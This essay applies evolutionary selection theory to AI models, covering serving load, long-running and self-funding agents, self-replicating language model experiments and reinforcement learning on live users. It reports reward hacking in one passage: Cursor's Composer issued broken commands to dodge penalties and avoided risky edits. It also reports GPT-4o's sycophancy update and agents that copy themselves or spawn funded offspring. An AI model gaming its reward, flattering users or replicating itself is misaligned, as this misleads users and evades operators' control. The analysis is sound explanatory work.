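The choice between the thread and the virtual instance matters when a product switches models. Congdon notes that some versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 send each message to a faster or a more deliberate model, depending on what the user asks. In Hull's terms, the resulting thread is one interactor with two replicators, the weights of each model. Biology has similar cases, since an animal carries thousands of genes, and two strains of the myxoma virus can share one rabbit. If the conversation goes well, both models benefit, and the operator has little reason to load one rather than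 the other. Selection between the two would require comparing conversations that used them in different proportions.

Congdon draws a more radical conclusion from model switching. Software could in principle alternate between two models at every token and still produce a coherent reply, so he suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of the single token. That may be right about identity, but it fails as an account of the interactor, because nobody renews or cancels a subscription over one token in isolation.

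### Load follows length

Hull's definition also requires the interaction to cause unequal copying. Apart from ratings that a developer might later train on, a conversation can influence how many copies are served in two main ways. It adds to the fleet's work, and operators load more copies when there is more work. It can also affect whether the user comes back or goes elsewhere.

The first route is quick, but it has little to do with whether the conversation went well. Nixon and colleagues followed one DeepSeek model on the hosting platform for two months. Users sent requests at a roughly steady rate, yet the number of served copies fell, closely tracking a decline in total tokens. The operator was responding to the amount of text going in and coming out.

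Suppose someone sends a chatbot a 200-token message asking it to fix a spreadsheet formula. In one version, a 400-token reply solves the problem and the conversation ends. In the other, the first five replies are wrong and the sixth works. If every message and reply is the same length as before, the served copies generate 2,400 output tokens instead of 400. The input grows faster because the whole history is sent with each new message, which *SOMA* (2026) identifies as the reason serving costs grow with the length of a conversation. The six inputs contain 200, 800, 1,400, 2,000, 2,600 and 3,200 tokens, or 10,200 in all, which is 51 times the input of the one-reply version. Perfect caching would cut the new input to 1,200 tokens, still six times as much.

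So the failing conversation requires more served copies. Failure doesn't always take longer, since a user may give up after one useless reply and a good language lesson may last an hour. But the load always depends on the conversation's length, which is a poor guide to its quality.

This route can still produce selection. If one model's weights tend to make its replies longer than another's, the operator needs to run more copies of it to serve the same number of users. Reasoning models, which generate working notes before they answer, are an example. Xiang and colleagues found that in requests to R1, the notes could be on average four times as long as the answers. This route favors longer replies, but the operator pays for them. An operator who charges a flat monthly fee has a good reason to replace a long-winded model with a brief one, and the long-winded model then loses copies because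 of its long replies.

### One conversation's share of a server

DeepSeek has published enough data about its serving system to estimate how much one conversation matters. Over 24 hours in February 2025, it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278. Each server had eight chips. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, these servers took in 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives the speed of each chip as up to 9,213 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or about 1,850 output tokens a second.

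We can estimate the size of a conversation from the year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues recorded, which averaged about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request. At Alibaba's average of 3.5 turns, a conversation would have about 20,500 input tokens and 1,440 output tokens. The two companies' users may differ, but DeepSeek's context length, averaged over output tokens, was 4,989 tokens, which suggests that its requests were of a similar size.

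| | Processing input | Generating output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one conversation | 20,500 | 1,440 |
| Tokens per second on one server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Server time for the conversation | 0.28 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Servers in one served copy | 4 | 18 |
| Chance of tipping an hourly scaling decision | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 670,000 |

The conversation needs about 0.38 seconds of one server's time, or one part in 230,000 of the server's day. The daily totals give a similar answer. Dividing server time by share of input gives the conversation 0.66 seconds, and dividing it by share of output gives 0.17 seconds, so the true figure should lie between the two.

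The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the operator loads just enough served copies each hour for that hour's work. If generating output needs 9.3 copies' worth of work, for example, the operator loads ten. One more conversation changes that number only if it pushes the total past a whole number. Totals can fall anywhere between whole numbers, so the chance of this equals the fraction of a served copy's hour that the conversation uses. For output, that is 0.10 out of 64,800 server-seconds (18 × 3,600).

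If the conversation tips the decision, 18 extra servers run for an hour. Multiplying that server time by the small chance of tipping the decision gives an average of 0.10 server-seconds of added capacity, exactly what the conversation used. The average is the same whether the operator adds servers one at a time or fifty at a time, because a conversation is proportionally less likely to trigger a larger step.

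In the spreadsheet example, the failing conversation takes about ten times as much server time as the successful one at these speeds, so it is about ten times as likely to be the reason for serving another copy.

Real operators depart from this model in ways that can reduce to zero the chance that a single conversation changes the number of copies running. DeepSeek moves servers from its chatbots to research and training at night. If it does so on a fixed schedule, no single conversation affects the number of copies that night, though each one may slightly affect the schedule for later weeks. An operator with no spare chips cannot load another copy however long the conversations become, so extra work only makes users wait.

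### Whether a tiny share is a cause

A conversation can be a cause of copying even though the odds are 670,000 to one against its making any difference. In most hours, the operator would have loaded the same number of served copies without it. Even when one conversation changes the operator's decision, the others may also have contributed.

But there need not be any such special conversation. If the hour's work passed the threshold by less than one conversation's worth, removing any conversation of ordinary size would have brought the total back below it, so every one of them made the difference. If the work passed the threshold by more than that, removing any single conversation would have changed nothing, so by this strict test no conversation caused the extra copy, although the conversations together did.

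The difficulty goes away if we count each conversation's effect on the expected number of copies. Fitness is already an expected number, so this fits the rest of the theory. An animal with a slightly better chance of surviving the winter is fitter even in a mild year when every animal survives. We can also consider a model's conversations as a class. If they all became 10% longer in both input and output, the fleet would need roughly 10% more capacity, which an operator could check by experiment.

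When a bird eats a peppered moth, the moth's copies of its genes are certain to be lost, but a conversation that ends badly destroys no copy of the model's weights because it contains none. Any effect depends on somebody's decision, which a single conversation usually doesn't change but occasionally changes a lot. These irregularities largely average out for a busy model, but for a model with a few dozen users, chance could easily matter more than how well the conversations went.

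### Whether the user comes back

The second route, through the user's later choices, is slower but does respond to quality. A user who gets a good answer may return with more questions, and each new conversation adds load. After a bad answer, the user may switch to a competitor, which moves that load to another model's weights.

The two routes can have opposite effects. In the spreadsheet example, the failing conversation uses about as much server time as ten successful ones, so it immediately adds nine conversations' worth of work. Suppose the user would otherwise have had 300 more successful conversations over the coming year. If the failure makes the user 1 percentage point more likely to leave, the expected loss is three conversations, so total work still increases. At 3 points the two effects cancel, and at 10 points the expected loss is 30 conversations. These figures are invented,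 but they show that the failure's effect on the weights' fitness depends on the period over which we count copies. It makes them fitter over an hour but probably less fit over a year.

Some of these departures are only drift, as when a user leaves because the network was down. Users often can't tell a network fault from a poor model, so some models lose users through bad luck. Over many conversations, though, a model that gives worse answers should lose more users.

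Some conversations matter much more than others, because a few customers send most of the requests. For one of Alibaba's models, Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the traffic. A client can be an application with many users, who may have no say in which model answers them. If they are unhappy, they complain to the owner or stop using the application, and the owner may eventually switch models. But when an engineer is trying out a model before building an application on it, one poor conversation could lose the model all the traffic that the application would have sent.

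Nixon and colleagues describe one heavy user who spent most of a month on a few models and briefly tried many others. They also found that the platform's most popular models changed considerably within a year, as newer models overtook the DeepSeek models that had dominated at first. Users may have compared models and moved to the better one, but price or novelty could also explain the shift, and request records don't show which did.

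## The long-running agent

If you ask a chatbot how to reorder a machine part, it explains the steps, while an agent carries them out. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent gathers quotes and picks a supplier. Once a manager approves the price, it orders the part and tracks the delivery. The approval may take two days and the delivery three weeks.

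### What a run adds to a conversation

Each step of a run works much like a reply in a conversation, with a served copy receiving text and generating more. But some of the new text is commands, such as to search the web or change a file. A program called a harness carries out each command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which generates the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has reached the goal, or until the harness or a person stops the run. The model chooses each step based on the goal and the latest result, whereas in a chat the user decides what happens next.

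The text grows with every command, but a model can process only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the text nears this limit, the harness usually has the model write a summary, which replaces the older text. A summary can leave out something that matters later. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent that brings back a bug it had fixed nine turns earlier. Agents therefore also keep plans and notes in files, which they can reread after the original text is gone. Osmani writes that these files let a run continue for days or weeks across many context windows and resume after a failure.

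The saved text is enough to restart a conversation, but a run also depends on what it has already done in the world. If the ordering agent's program crashes just after placing an order and restarts from an old transcript, it might buy the parts twice. Prakash solves this by recording the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, skips the steps already on record and rebuilds its state from their results.

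### How long runs last

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which publishes a chart of the length of task that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the length is the time human testers took. A model may need far less time, so the chart does not measure how long a run lasts.

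OpenAI uses the same kind of measure for Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual users made at least one request that would take a person over an hour, and 25.6% made one that would take over eight hours. A language model made these estimates, so they are rough. For actual running time, OpenAI says only that agents can work independently for minutes or hours. Its heaviest internal users, those at the 99th percentile, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That requires an average of at least 2.5 agents working at once, so we can infer little from the total about the length of any one run.

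Runs can last much longer in calendar time, because agents spend so much time waiting. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that continue indefinitely but sleep most of the time. An incoming event or a timer wakes the agent, which does a job, saves a record and goes back to sleep. While it sleeps, no served copy does any work for it.

Other developers want agents that run continuously. In Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an open-source harness built with MIT, the model keeps generating thoughts between messages, and a message from a person is added to that stream of thoughts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex sets itself follow-up tasks and works until someone puts it to sleep.

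### Why a run resembles an organism

A long-running agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions, much as a beaver has to live with a leak in its own dam. If a coding agent renames a function in one file but overlooks another file that still uses the old name, the program may fail an hour later, and the agent has to find out why. An ordering agent that picks an unreliable supplier is itself left without parts. After an ordinary conversation, by contrast, the consequences of bad advice fall mostly on the user, and the model receives no sign of them unless the user comes back to complain.

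Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that the dam is one of the effects of the beaver's genes, although it is not part of the beaver's body. We can treat the files an agent edits in the same way. They are outside the model, but different weights would have produced different files, and the state of the files affects whether the task succeeds.

A run also has more of the three properties Prieto distinguishes than a conversation does. Its steps affect one another through the files as well as the text, which gives it more unity. It has a more definite identity, since two runs that start from the same instruction soon differ if only one meets an error. It has some autonomy too, because it can continue for hours without anyone typing.

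That autonomy is limited, though. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. A researcher can rescue a run that the model would have failed, so run results reflect the model's weights less closely than if the agents worked alone.

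### Helper agents

An agent can also start other agents, often called subagents, and give each one part of the task. Each subagent works with its own text and tools and returns a short report, so the lead agent's context window doesn't fill up with details. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents its researchers run at once. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

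Helpers make it harder to say where a run begins and ends. A helper's work matters mainly through the lead agent's result. Similarly, most worker bees never reproduce, so a worker's foraging matters to her genes mainly through what it does for the colony. Suppose three helpers look for the cause of a fault and only one finds it. The user gets a working program and may never learn that the other two failed. Improving one of the failed searches would have changed nothing except perhaps the cost, so it makes sense to count the helpers as parts of the run rather than as separate candidates.

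Agents that a person starts separately are a harder case. Two of them may edit the same program, and if one breaks the tests, the other can't check its own work. Their parts then affect one another's success, so by Prieto's minimal standard they could form a single whole. By the same reasoning, all the agents that share a company's files might belong to one very large interactor. But separate runs may interfere only occasionally, while the steps within a run affect one another constantly. If an engineer accepts or rejects the work of five agents as one package, the five also succeed or fail together in that decision, whoever started them.

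### Changing models partway

A run can use more than one set of weights. Coding tools such as Claude Code let the user switch models during a task, and a lead agent may hand routine searches to helpers that run on a cheaper model. If the operator withdraws a model during a run that lasts for months, its replacement can carry on from the transcript, notes and files. The new model can't use the old cache, as Beckmann and Butlin pointed out for conversations, but this matters less if the agent has written down its plan.

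Sometimes software switches an agent's model automatically. Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program that runs an agent that has its own money. When the agent's balance runs low, the program moves it to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. The agent keeps running by giving up the weights it was using, so the expensive model loses a user even if the run later recovers. A moth cannot save itself by discarding its genes, so its survival and the fate of its genes are much more closely linked.

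A long-running agent is better compared to an animal with its gut bacteria, which can change during the animal's lifetime. The animal's health doesn't show which bacteria contributed to it. Similarly, when a run plans with one model and searches with another, its success doesn't favour one model over the other, and the same is true of conversations that switch models. The run's success can favour the pair over a rival company's pair, as well as the harness, which people also copy.

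### A hosted run that finishes its task

Most runs take place on an operator's servers and end without changing the model. An agent may spend three hours repairing a payroll program. When it succeeds, the company has a working program, and the served copies go on to other requests. The repair's success doesn't change the master file or lead anyone to make a new copy of it. Developers may later train on records of such runs, but the run itself involves no training.

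A hosted run can still affect the weights in the same ways as a conversation, through the load it creates and through the customer's later choices. The load can be very large. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analysed the engineering firm's own archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. Only 52 of them used a mode that keeps the agent working towards a goal, but they accounted for half of all input tokens, averaging about 72 times as many per session as the rest.

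Much of this text can come from waiting. In goal mode, the software restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the agent had to keep checking whether the event it was waiting for had happened. Each check meant rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens, although caching may have avoided much of that computation. An agent that waits inefficiently can therefore put more load on the fleet than one that works well.

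The customer's later choices are a better guide to quality, and long runs should make differences between models easier to notice. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. On a task of 10 steps, the first model succeeds 90% of the time and the second 82%. On a task of 100 steps, they succeed 37% and 13% of the time, so the better model is nearly three times as likely to succeed. However, agents correct many of their own errors. If both models corrected nine errors in ten, their success rates on the 100-step task would be 90% and 82%, the same as on the 10-step task without correction.

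Anthropic's models also seem to differ more on long tasks. Anthropic reports that moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, but by only 40% on typical workloads. With a fixed budget, a customer who switched could solve about 4.5 times as many long tasks but only about 1.7 times as many typical ones. Long tasks therefore give customers a much stronger reason to switch, and each customer who switches moves work from the old weights to the new.

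But customers can only respond to differences they notice. They soon find out whether a payroll program works, but may take months to learn whether an agent proposed a good research direction. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff, who were experts looking for faults, judged none of the designs useful. An ordinary customer might accept a poor plan and keep using the model that wrote it.

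### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers have built agents that have to earn money to keep working. An agent started with Conway Research's program has a cryptocurrency wallet and stops when its balance reaches zero. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* describes a platform with the same rule. Each agent there starts with a deposit, which it spends on a language model, other computing and transaction fees. It can earn more by selling small services to people or other agents.

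The results so far look modest. samiopenlife's blog post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, written in the voice of an AI agent, describes an agent that cost about $30 a day and earned back 2% of that, so somebody else must have paid the remaining $2,320. This is one agent's own account, and others may do better. build or die, which wants people to start more agents, says that many of its agents earn money, but an agent can earn money without covering its costs. Agents also can't support themselves as a group by buying one another's services, because those payments only move money between agents, while computing bills take money out of the group.

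If an agent does cover its costs, the survival of its run depends on its performance, much as an animal's survival depends on finding food. The weights would remain on the servers of the company that rents out access to them even if the agent went bankrupt.

Conway Research also designed its agents to reproduce. A successful agent sets up a new sandbox (a separate computing environment), puts money in the new agent's wallet and writes its starting instructions. The child inherits this text and money, along with a set of rules. It doesn't inherit weights, because parent and child both rent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 one request at a time, and the child can use a different model from its parent. The child's requests might lead an operator to load another copy of the model it uses, but any new customer's requests could do the same.

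Selection among such agents would act mainly on their instructions and notes. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical family of agents that do paid jobs and pass on what they have learned. One agent wins more work by bidding below the usual price, and its descendants inherit the strategy. Another tries harder jobs, fails and runs out of money. If both use the same weights, the notes meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, pass to offspring and affect survival, but the weights don't vary. The run would then be an interactor for the notes, and the model would be part of the environment.

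The result would be different if the agent rented its own chips and loaded a model with published weights. Its earnings would keep a copy of the model running, and that copy would disappear when the money ran out. If the agent paid for a second machine and started a child there, the child would need its own copy of the weights. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and California, sketches an agent that earns money online, pays its running costs and launches new instances in the cloud. If each instance ran its own weights, a successful agent would make more copies of them. Safety evaluators also test whether agents could copy themselves.

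### Training that copies the better performer

In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, a network's weights are copied as a direct result of its good performance. Software trains a group of networks side by side with different settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. From time to time it replaces the weights and settings of the worst-scoring networks with those of the best, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training.

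Suppose 20 networks are learning a game, and at each comparison the software replaces the bottom four with copies of the top four. The top four sets of weights now have two copies each, the middle 12 have one, and the bottom four have none. The networks differed, their scores determined how many copies they left, and each copy began with its parent's weights, so Lewontin's three conditions hold. Training then changes the copies in different ways, which supplies new variation for the next comparison.

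The interactor here depends on how often the software compares the networks. Suppose one network wins 60% of its games and another wins 50%. After a single game each, the better network is ahead 30% of the time, the worse one is ahead 20% of the time, and otherwise they are level. If the software copied weights at that point, the choice would depend on a single game and would often be wrong. After 100 games each, the better network is ahead about 90% of the time. The copying then depends on its whole record, to which any single game contributes only a little.

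The method suits networks small enough to train by the dozen. Waymo, the self-driving car company, reported using it in 2019 for networks that detect pedestrians and other road users, and software libraries such as Ray Tune still offer it. Researchers have also begun to evolve populations of language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites recent projects that merge and mutate the weights of whole models, and others that evolve adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. In all of these cases, an outside program copies the networks or adapters.

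### Language models that build their own offspring

Hintze asked whether a language model could reproduce itself and then evolve, and compared five ways it might do so. Other researchers had already shown that an agent can copy its own weights file, and Hintze discussed the last of the five methods without testing it.

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Weights in the models tested |
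|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The exact weights | None | Not tested by Hintze |
| Writing a genome | The text of a program | Errors in writing it out | Up to 1.2 million |
| Copying and mutating the weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | 10,761 |
| Teaching a new model | A program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | 600 million |
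| Copying and further training | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so in most of the experiments it passed on a recipe. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the model wrote a short program that Hintze called its genome. A controlled environment, which he called the box, ran the program. The program built a new network and trained it to write the same program in response to the same prompt, and the cycle began again. Because the networks choose each character partly at random, they sometimes make copying errors, which serve as mutations.

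Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14, and every error was fatal. One offspring saved its network under a name that the box didn't look for. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one descendant the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

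To see whether selection could improve such a model, he started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor ancestor with about 27,000 weights. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. In each generation, every network had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. If its own training used C trillion, and each offspring cost one trillion, then the number of offspring it could produce was

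k = 40 − C, rounded down, or zero if C was greater than 40.

The ancestor used 15.6 trillion operations and could have 24 offspring. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies because of two mutations. The first made training take more compute, so its carrier had 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies, compared with two of the ancestor's. The second reduced the compute needed for training, and its carrier had 25 offspring, 21 of them exact copies.

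The number of exact copies mattered more than speed. In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little training they used. A network that had barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In these experiments, the replicator is the genome, because each new network learns its weights from scratch and inherits no structure from its parent's weights. Hintze next reversed this by giving a network of 10,761 weights a program that copied those weights and changed a few at random. The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Each of the 80 test blocks that a network handled correctly multiplied its chance of becoming a parent by 1.2, so a network that got 44 right was about twice as likely to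 be chosen as one that got 40. Good performance therefore caused weights to be copied.

But the networks hardly improved. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half the blocks correctly, and its descendants averaged only 57% to 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out, because mutations damaged the code that did the copying.

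Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the same two-character error turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it. From then on, parents produced exact copies of themselves. These networks took over because none of their offspring carried a new fatal error, but their descendants could no longer improve at the game. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving any offspring identical to its parent a fitness of zero, and all 80 new populations died out.

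A lineage that is copied exactly produces no new variation, but selection can still act between lineages that already differ, such as an operator's models, until one has replaced the rest. Population-based training keeps producing variation because training continues after each round of copying.

A larger model could in principle teach its offspring instead of copying itself exactly, but this took a lot of computing time. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, to generate text and trained a new network of the same design on it. After two billion tokens, most of the offspring's attempts to write out the genome worked, but it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on benchmarks. The process took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. Training 100 better offspring, each on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half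 years on one consumer graphics card.

Hintze thinks the most promising approach for a capable model would be to copy its weights and train the copy further on a text that it inherits and varies. The copy would keep most of what its parent had learned, and the training would add the variation that exact copying lacks.

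## Training on the results of conversations and agent runs

A conversation or agent run affects the weights indirectly when it changes an operator's load or a customer's plans. Some companies also train their models on the results, which changes the weights themselves. A user who presses a thumbs-down button can then affect later versions of the model, though usually by little.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. Software gives each of the model's attempts at a task a number, called a reward, and adjusts the weights so that attempts like those with high rewards become more likely. The usual way to calculate the adjustment is a *policy gradient*, where "policy" means the model's probabilities of producing each possible output.

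### One training step in numbers

Suppose a coding model has to fix a bug, and the training software runs it eight times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model generates text partly at random. In two attempts it reads the error log before changing anything, and both repairs work. In the other six it guesses at the cause, and two of those repairs work. A working repair earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0.

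The average reward is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above the average and each failure 0.5 below it. For every attempt, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of that attempt, then multiplies the result by the attempt's difference from the average. It combines the results for all eight attempts and uses the total to adjust the weights. The two lucky guesses push the model towards guessing, but the four failed guesses push it away more strongly.

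A real model has billions of weights, but we can follow the arithmetic if we imagine one with only two dials, one for reading the log and one for guessing. They start at settings that give probabilities of 25% and 75%. The calculation then reduces to

change in dial = step size × probability of the approach × (its average reward − the group's average reward).

With a step size of 1, the change is 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 for reading the log and 0.75 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.125 for guessing. The dials work on a logarithmic scale, so these changes multiply the odds of reading the log by about 1.28. Its probability rises from 25% to 30%, and the chance of a successful repair rises from 50% to 53%. The software then discards the attempts and starts again with the adjusted weights.

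A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares attempts in roughly this way, though it also rescales the differences.

### The replicator equation and where it stops fitting

Evolutionary theorists describe selection in a large population with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its fitness − the average fitness).

This looks like the rule for the dials, with probability in place of share and reward in place of fitness. A learner that reads the log 25% of the time can stand for a population in which 25% of the members always read it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence. The match is exact for some learning rules. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Börgers and Sarin proved this in 1997 for a simple rule called Cross learning,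 provided the steps are extremely small.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary policy gradients match the replicator equation only approximately. This is because the rule above gives the change in the dial, while the replicator equation gives the change in the share. A variant called the natural gradient corrects for this and matches the equation exactly.

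The difference matters most for rare behaviour, because a good approach that the model hardly ever tries spreads much more slowly under the ordinary policy gradient than an equally rare good gene would. Under the replicator equation, log-reading in our example would initially grow at a rate of 50% per unit of time from a 25% share and 66% from a 1% share, because a rare type competes with a lower average. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the rates are 19% and 1.3%.

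The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient also differ when two approaches work equally well. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between them constant, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient the ratio shifts further toward the more common one. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model GRPO with a version of the replicator equation and find that the ratio stays constant on average. But each update uses a limited number of attempts, so the ratio drifts by chance, as gene frequencies do in a small population. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO on a task with three equally correct answers. Even when the model began with equal probabilities for all three, one answer took over within 300 training steps.

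Hull's distinction between selection and drift therefore also applies inside the model. Training favours correct answers because they get more reward, but which correct answer survives can depend on chance. Some developers add a bonus for varied outputs to prevent this, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* pairs that bonus with mutation.

The equation also assumes that the types stay the same while their shares change. In a real network, all behaviours depend on the same weights, so an update that encourages log-reading may also change how the model writes poetry.

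### Training on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI models built in, trains on its users' decisions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key or ignores it. By 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

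0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Training therefore favours showing nothing when the chance is below 25%.

The policy gradient requires attempts from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each new checkpoint to users before it could calculate the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

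Cursor also trains an agent, Composer. In much of its training, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk, different attempts start from the same request and files, and each whole attempt, including its tool use, is one unit of experience. Nobody can rerun a live user's session this way, but it contains real reactions, which a simulated user may not reproduce.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports how Cursor trains Composer on live sessions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results haven't clearly worsened. In an A/B test, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

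The behaviours that spread through this training depend on what the reward counts. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing a broken command, and broken commands became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code that Composer didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward again.

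Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to change as agents work longer. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user who returns after several hours will react less often but will be judging a finished piece of work. The result of a whole run would then determine the reward for all its steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in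 check.

The ratings were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. No one could have predicted their combined effect by adding up the separate ones, much as the effect of a sickle-cell gene depends on the gene it is paired with.

The update also did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering reply can please a user today but serve them badly over a year, just as a failed conversation can raise a model's load in the short run but lose it customers later.

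### What the training copies

An ordinary training update starts with one file of weights and produces one new file. If Cursor's users had reacted differently during a five-hour cycle, the new file would have contained slightly different numbers. A conversation can therefore change what the next copy contains without changing how many copies there are. Hull's definition requires the interaction to cause differential replication, but here it doesn't cause any rival set of weights to leave fewer copies.

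Training makes a pattern of behaviour more common. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on an equal mixture of transcripts from two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same. After the first stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

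They then used reinforcement learning with only A-labelled questions, rewarding correct answers. The reward did not refer to the names, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled questions. The same thing happened when the two patterns differed in reasoning language, English or Chinese, instead of name.

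Alice had replaced Bob within one set of weights. If we treat the two patterns as types in a population, each answer is an interactor for the pattern that produced it, because the reward is given for the answer. But both patterns were in the same file throughout, and anyone who copied that file, before or after training, copied one set of weights.

Whether this counts as selection is an old question about learning. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often, which psychologists call operant learning. In *A general account of selection* (2001), Hull, Langman and Glenn tried to define selection to cover operant learning as well as evolution and the immune system. They require replication to alternate with interaction, so that the interaction determines which changes are passed on more than others. William Baum uses a broader definition in *Behavior and the General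 Evolutionary Process*. He thinks that copying is only one kind of recurrence, and that selection occurs whenever some variants recur more often than others.

On Baum's view the Alice pattern was selected, and on a stricter view it may only have been learned. The answer about the weights is the same either way, because they had no rival that left fewer copies. As Hull and colleagues point out, what a rat learns is lost when it dies, but what a model learns reaches every served copy that the operator later loads from the updated file.

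### Parents, offspring and inherited learning

One objection is that each update produces a successor, so the old weights do leave offspring. On that view, Cursor's model would go through nearly five generations a day at one update every five hours.

I think this is a fair description of the lineage, but it doesn't explain how replication could be *differential*. If every parent has exactly one child, no parent is fitter than any other, however much the children differ from their parents. The Price equation divides evolutionary change into unequal copying and change between parent and offspring, and the entire update would fall in the second category.

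Selection changes the shares of variants that exist. The checkpoints that different ratings would have produced were never made, so the update did not select the new checkpoint over them.

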